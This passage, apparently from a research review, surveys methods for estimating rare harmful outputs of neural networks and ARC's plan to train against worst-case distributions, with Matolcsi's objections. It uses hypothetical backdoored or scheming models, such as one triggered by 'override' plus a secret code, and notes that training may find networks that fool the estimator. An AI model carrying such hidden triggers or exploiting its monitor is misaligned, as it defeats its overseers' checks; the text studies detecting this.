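Wu and Hilton's models always give the same output for the same input, so all the randomness is in the input. Other recent methods average over something different. For example, Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Rico Angell and co-authors that fixes the prompt and estimates how often repeated sampling produces a harmful answer. The method samples answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and then reweights them, which takes far fewer samples than direct sampling. Because each estimate covers only one prompt, other prompts could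 still have a high probability of producing a harmful answer.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Erik Jones and co-authors, estimates the probability that a model produces an unwanted behaviour on each of a set of test prompts. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how the risk grows with many more prompts. For example, if the highest probability were $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts, $10^{-5}$ among 1,000 and $10^{-4}$ among 10,000, continuing the trend would give $10^{-2}$ among a million.

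This method could give useful warning of ordinary failures that become more likely with scale. But it assumes that untested prompts continue the pattern of the tested ones, and a mechanistic estimator is supposed to avoid that assumption. If a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, tests on prompts without those factors would show no trend toward the failure.

### Rare events in random networks

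Mechanistic estimation has done better on random networks. In their 2026 paper, Wilson Wu (not Gabriel Wu, of the language-model experiments) and colleagues replaced the final ReLU of each network with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The network's average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3, which is often very small. The networks had four hidden layers of width 256, counting the threshold layer as the last.

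They applied cumulant propagation up to the third order, which took about as many arithmetic operations as 5,695 ordinary runs. Sampling with $N = 5{,}695$ runs is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below $1/N$, or about one in 5,700. At a probability 100 times lower, sampling has a typical relative error of about 1,000% and guessing zero has an error of 100%, while cumulant propagation had an error of under 30%. It remained more accurate than every baseline they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$, or around one in 50 million.

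This is the clearest case so far of estimating the probability of an event without observing it. The result covers only random networks, 205 in total.

ARC itself describes two basic flaws in methods that model one layer of activations at a time. The first is that these methods discard information about how earlier layers computed their outputs. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes/no function $h(x)$ that looks random, and the next layer computes $h(x)$ again and checks that the two answers agree. They always agree, but a method that has discarded how the first answer was computed gives them a 50% chance of agreeing. With 40 such checks on unrelated functions, it would assign a probability of about $10^{-12}$ to something that always happens.

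The second flaw appears when an estimator only allows for activations that some real input could produce. Suppose a function is equally likely to return 0 on all $N$ inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it returns 1 is $1/(2N)$. But if every set of activations in the estimator's model comes from a real input, the estimate is positive only if the model includes an input on which the function returns 1. Such an input is hard to find even if it exists, so the estimate will almost always be 0.

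A good estimator has to allow for combinations of activations that can't occur. But if it does this carelessly and the network checks its own activations for consistency, the estimator will wrongly predict that some checks fail. ARC suggests working with summary statistics such as averages of products, without requiring that any real distribution match them all.

### Training against the worst distribution

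In adversarial training, a red team searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model on what the team finds. This does nothing about inputs that the red team can't find. ARC's alternative is to have an attacker look for a *distribution* with a high estimated risk. Let $G(\theta, D)$ be the estimated probability of catastrophe for a model with weights $\theta$ on inputs from $D$. Training then aims for

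$$\min_\theta\,\max_{D\in\mathcal D}\,G(\theta,D),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of distributions the attacker may choose from.

This connects the average case to the worst case. If $\mathcal D$ contains a single distribution, the developer only reduces an average. If it contains every distribution and the estimates are exact, the attacker can put all the probability on one catastrophic input, so the maximum is 1 whenever such an input exists. Between these extremes, suppose training lowers the true probability to at most $p$ on every distribution in $\mathcal D$. If at least one of these distributions dominates the distribution in use with factor $\lambda$, the risk in use is at most $\lambda p$.

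With an estimator for small probabilities, the attacker no longer has to know the trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves when it reads "override" followed by a secret 12-digit code. An attacker who suspects a code but doesn't know the digits could propose "override" followed by 12 random digits. Finding the code by trial and error would take up to a trillion attempts, but an estimator that detected the weights comparing the input with the code could put the risk at $10^{-12}$ right away. Developers could then try to train the model not to make this comparison, even though no one had ever seen it misbehave.

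How much this adds depends on the estimator. As Wu and Hilton explain, lowering an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Activation extrapolation and mechanistic estimation don't need such inputs, so they could give a training signal even when a red team has found none. Similarly, Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary gradient descent would not account for a dangerous event that never occurs during training, while training on a mechanistic estimate could teach the model to avoid it. So far they have trained only a tiny network this way, to imitate a random one.

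### Matolcsi's objections

An estimate of everyday risks has to reflect the inputs people actually send. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is $8\times10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, it is $2\times10^{-4}$, or 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so analyzing the weights alone cannot determine it.

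When Matolcsi worked at ARC, its answer was that the estimate only has to be as good as the information in the model. If the model's weights reflect a link between untruth and unkindness, an explanation should capture it. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but doubts that it helps with everyday misbehaviour, because a model usually contains no information about how often people will trigger that misbehaviour.

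He also says he never understood what "as well as the model knows" means, despite asking about it for over a year. If it means extracting the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own trigger, he thinks this is the old problem of getting a model to reveal any other belief. The relevant information would be in the one moment when the model makes its plan, and tracking distributions through the network wouldn't help find it.

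*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a partial answer using the example of a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. If the formula has $m$ random clauses, each satisfied with probability $7/8$, then the probability of catastrophe, averaged over such formulas, is $(7/8)^m$. Structure visible in a particular formula can improve this estimate. For example, if one variable appears in 20 clauses and setting it to true satisfies all of them, the estimate rises about sevenfold. The estimate could still be far too low if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it. ARC therefore wants to start from an estimate for a random model and update it throughout training, in line with its plan to build explanations alongside the network. This proposal clarifies what "as well as the training process" means but does not provide a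 method for achieving it.

In a 2026 comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC distinguishes more firmly than before between what must be explained and what can be learned from examples. It now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, such as how losing a queen affects a model's chances in chess against a given opponent. Only facts about outside data would have to be learned, with a preference for simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so the estimator shouldn't assume it. The proposal would answer much of the objection if it worked, but ARC hasn't tested it and says it must first be able to explain networks in computational settings.

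Matolcsi next objects that it is very hard for the attacker to describe a distribution in which every sample is a realistic prompt. Guessing that a model might misbehave on that distribution, without being able to name a single bad prompt, seems harder still. ARC points out that any procedure for turning random choices into prompts defines a distribution, so a red team already defines one, and that the procedure can use other AI systems. But analysing such a distribution also means explaining the AI system that generates the prompts, and the problem of facts about the world comes back because that system was trained on real data.

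Finally, training against a faulty estimate could be dangerous. Suppose an estimator is accurate on almost all networks but gives a risk near zero for a few unsafe ones. It would probably give a sound answer if developers used it once to check a finished model. But if they train a model to lower the estimate, gradient descent may find one of those few networks, because an error in the estimate can lower it just as well as a real reduction in risk. ARC's plan to keep updating the estimate during training might help, since the updates would also have to account for training moving toward such networks, but nobody has shown that they would keep the estimate accurate. Matolcsi still considers training on estimated risks promising, and thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be fairly useful.
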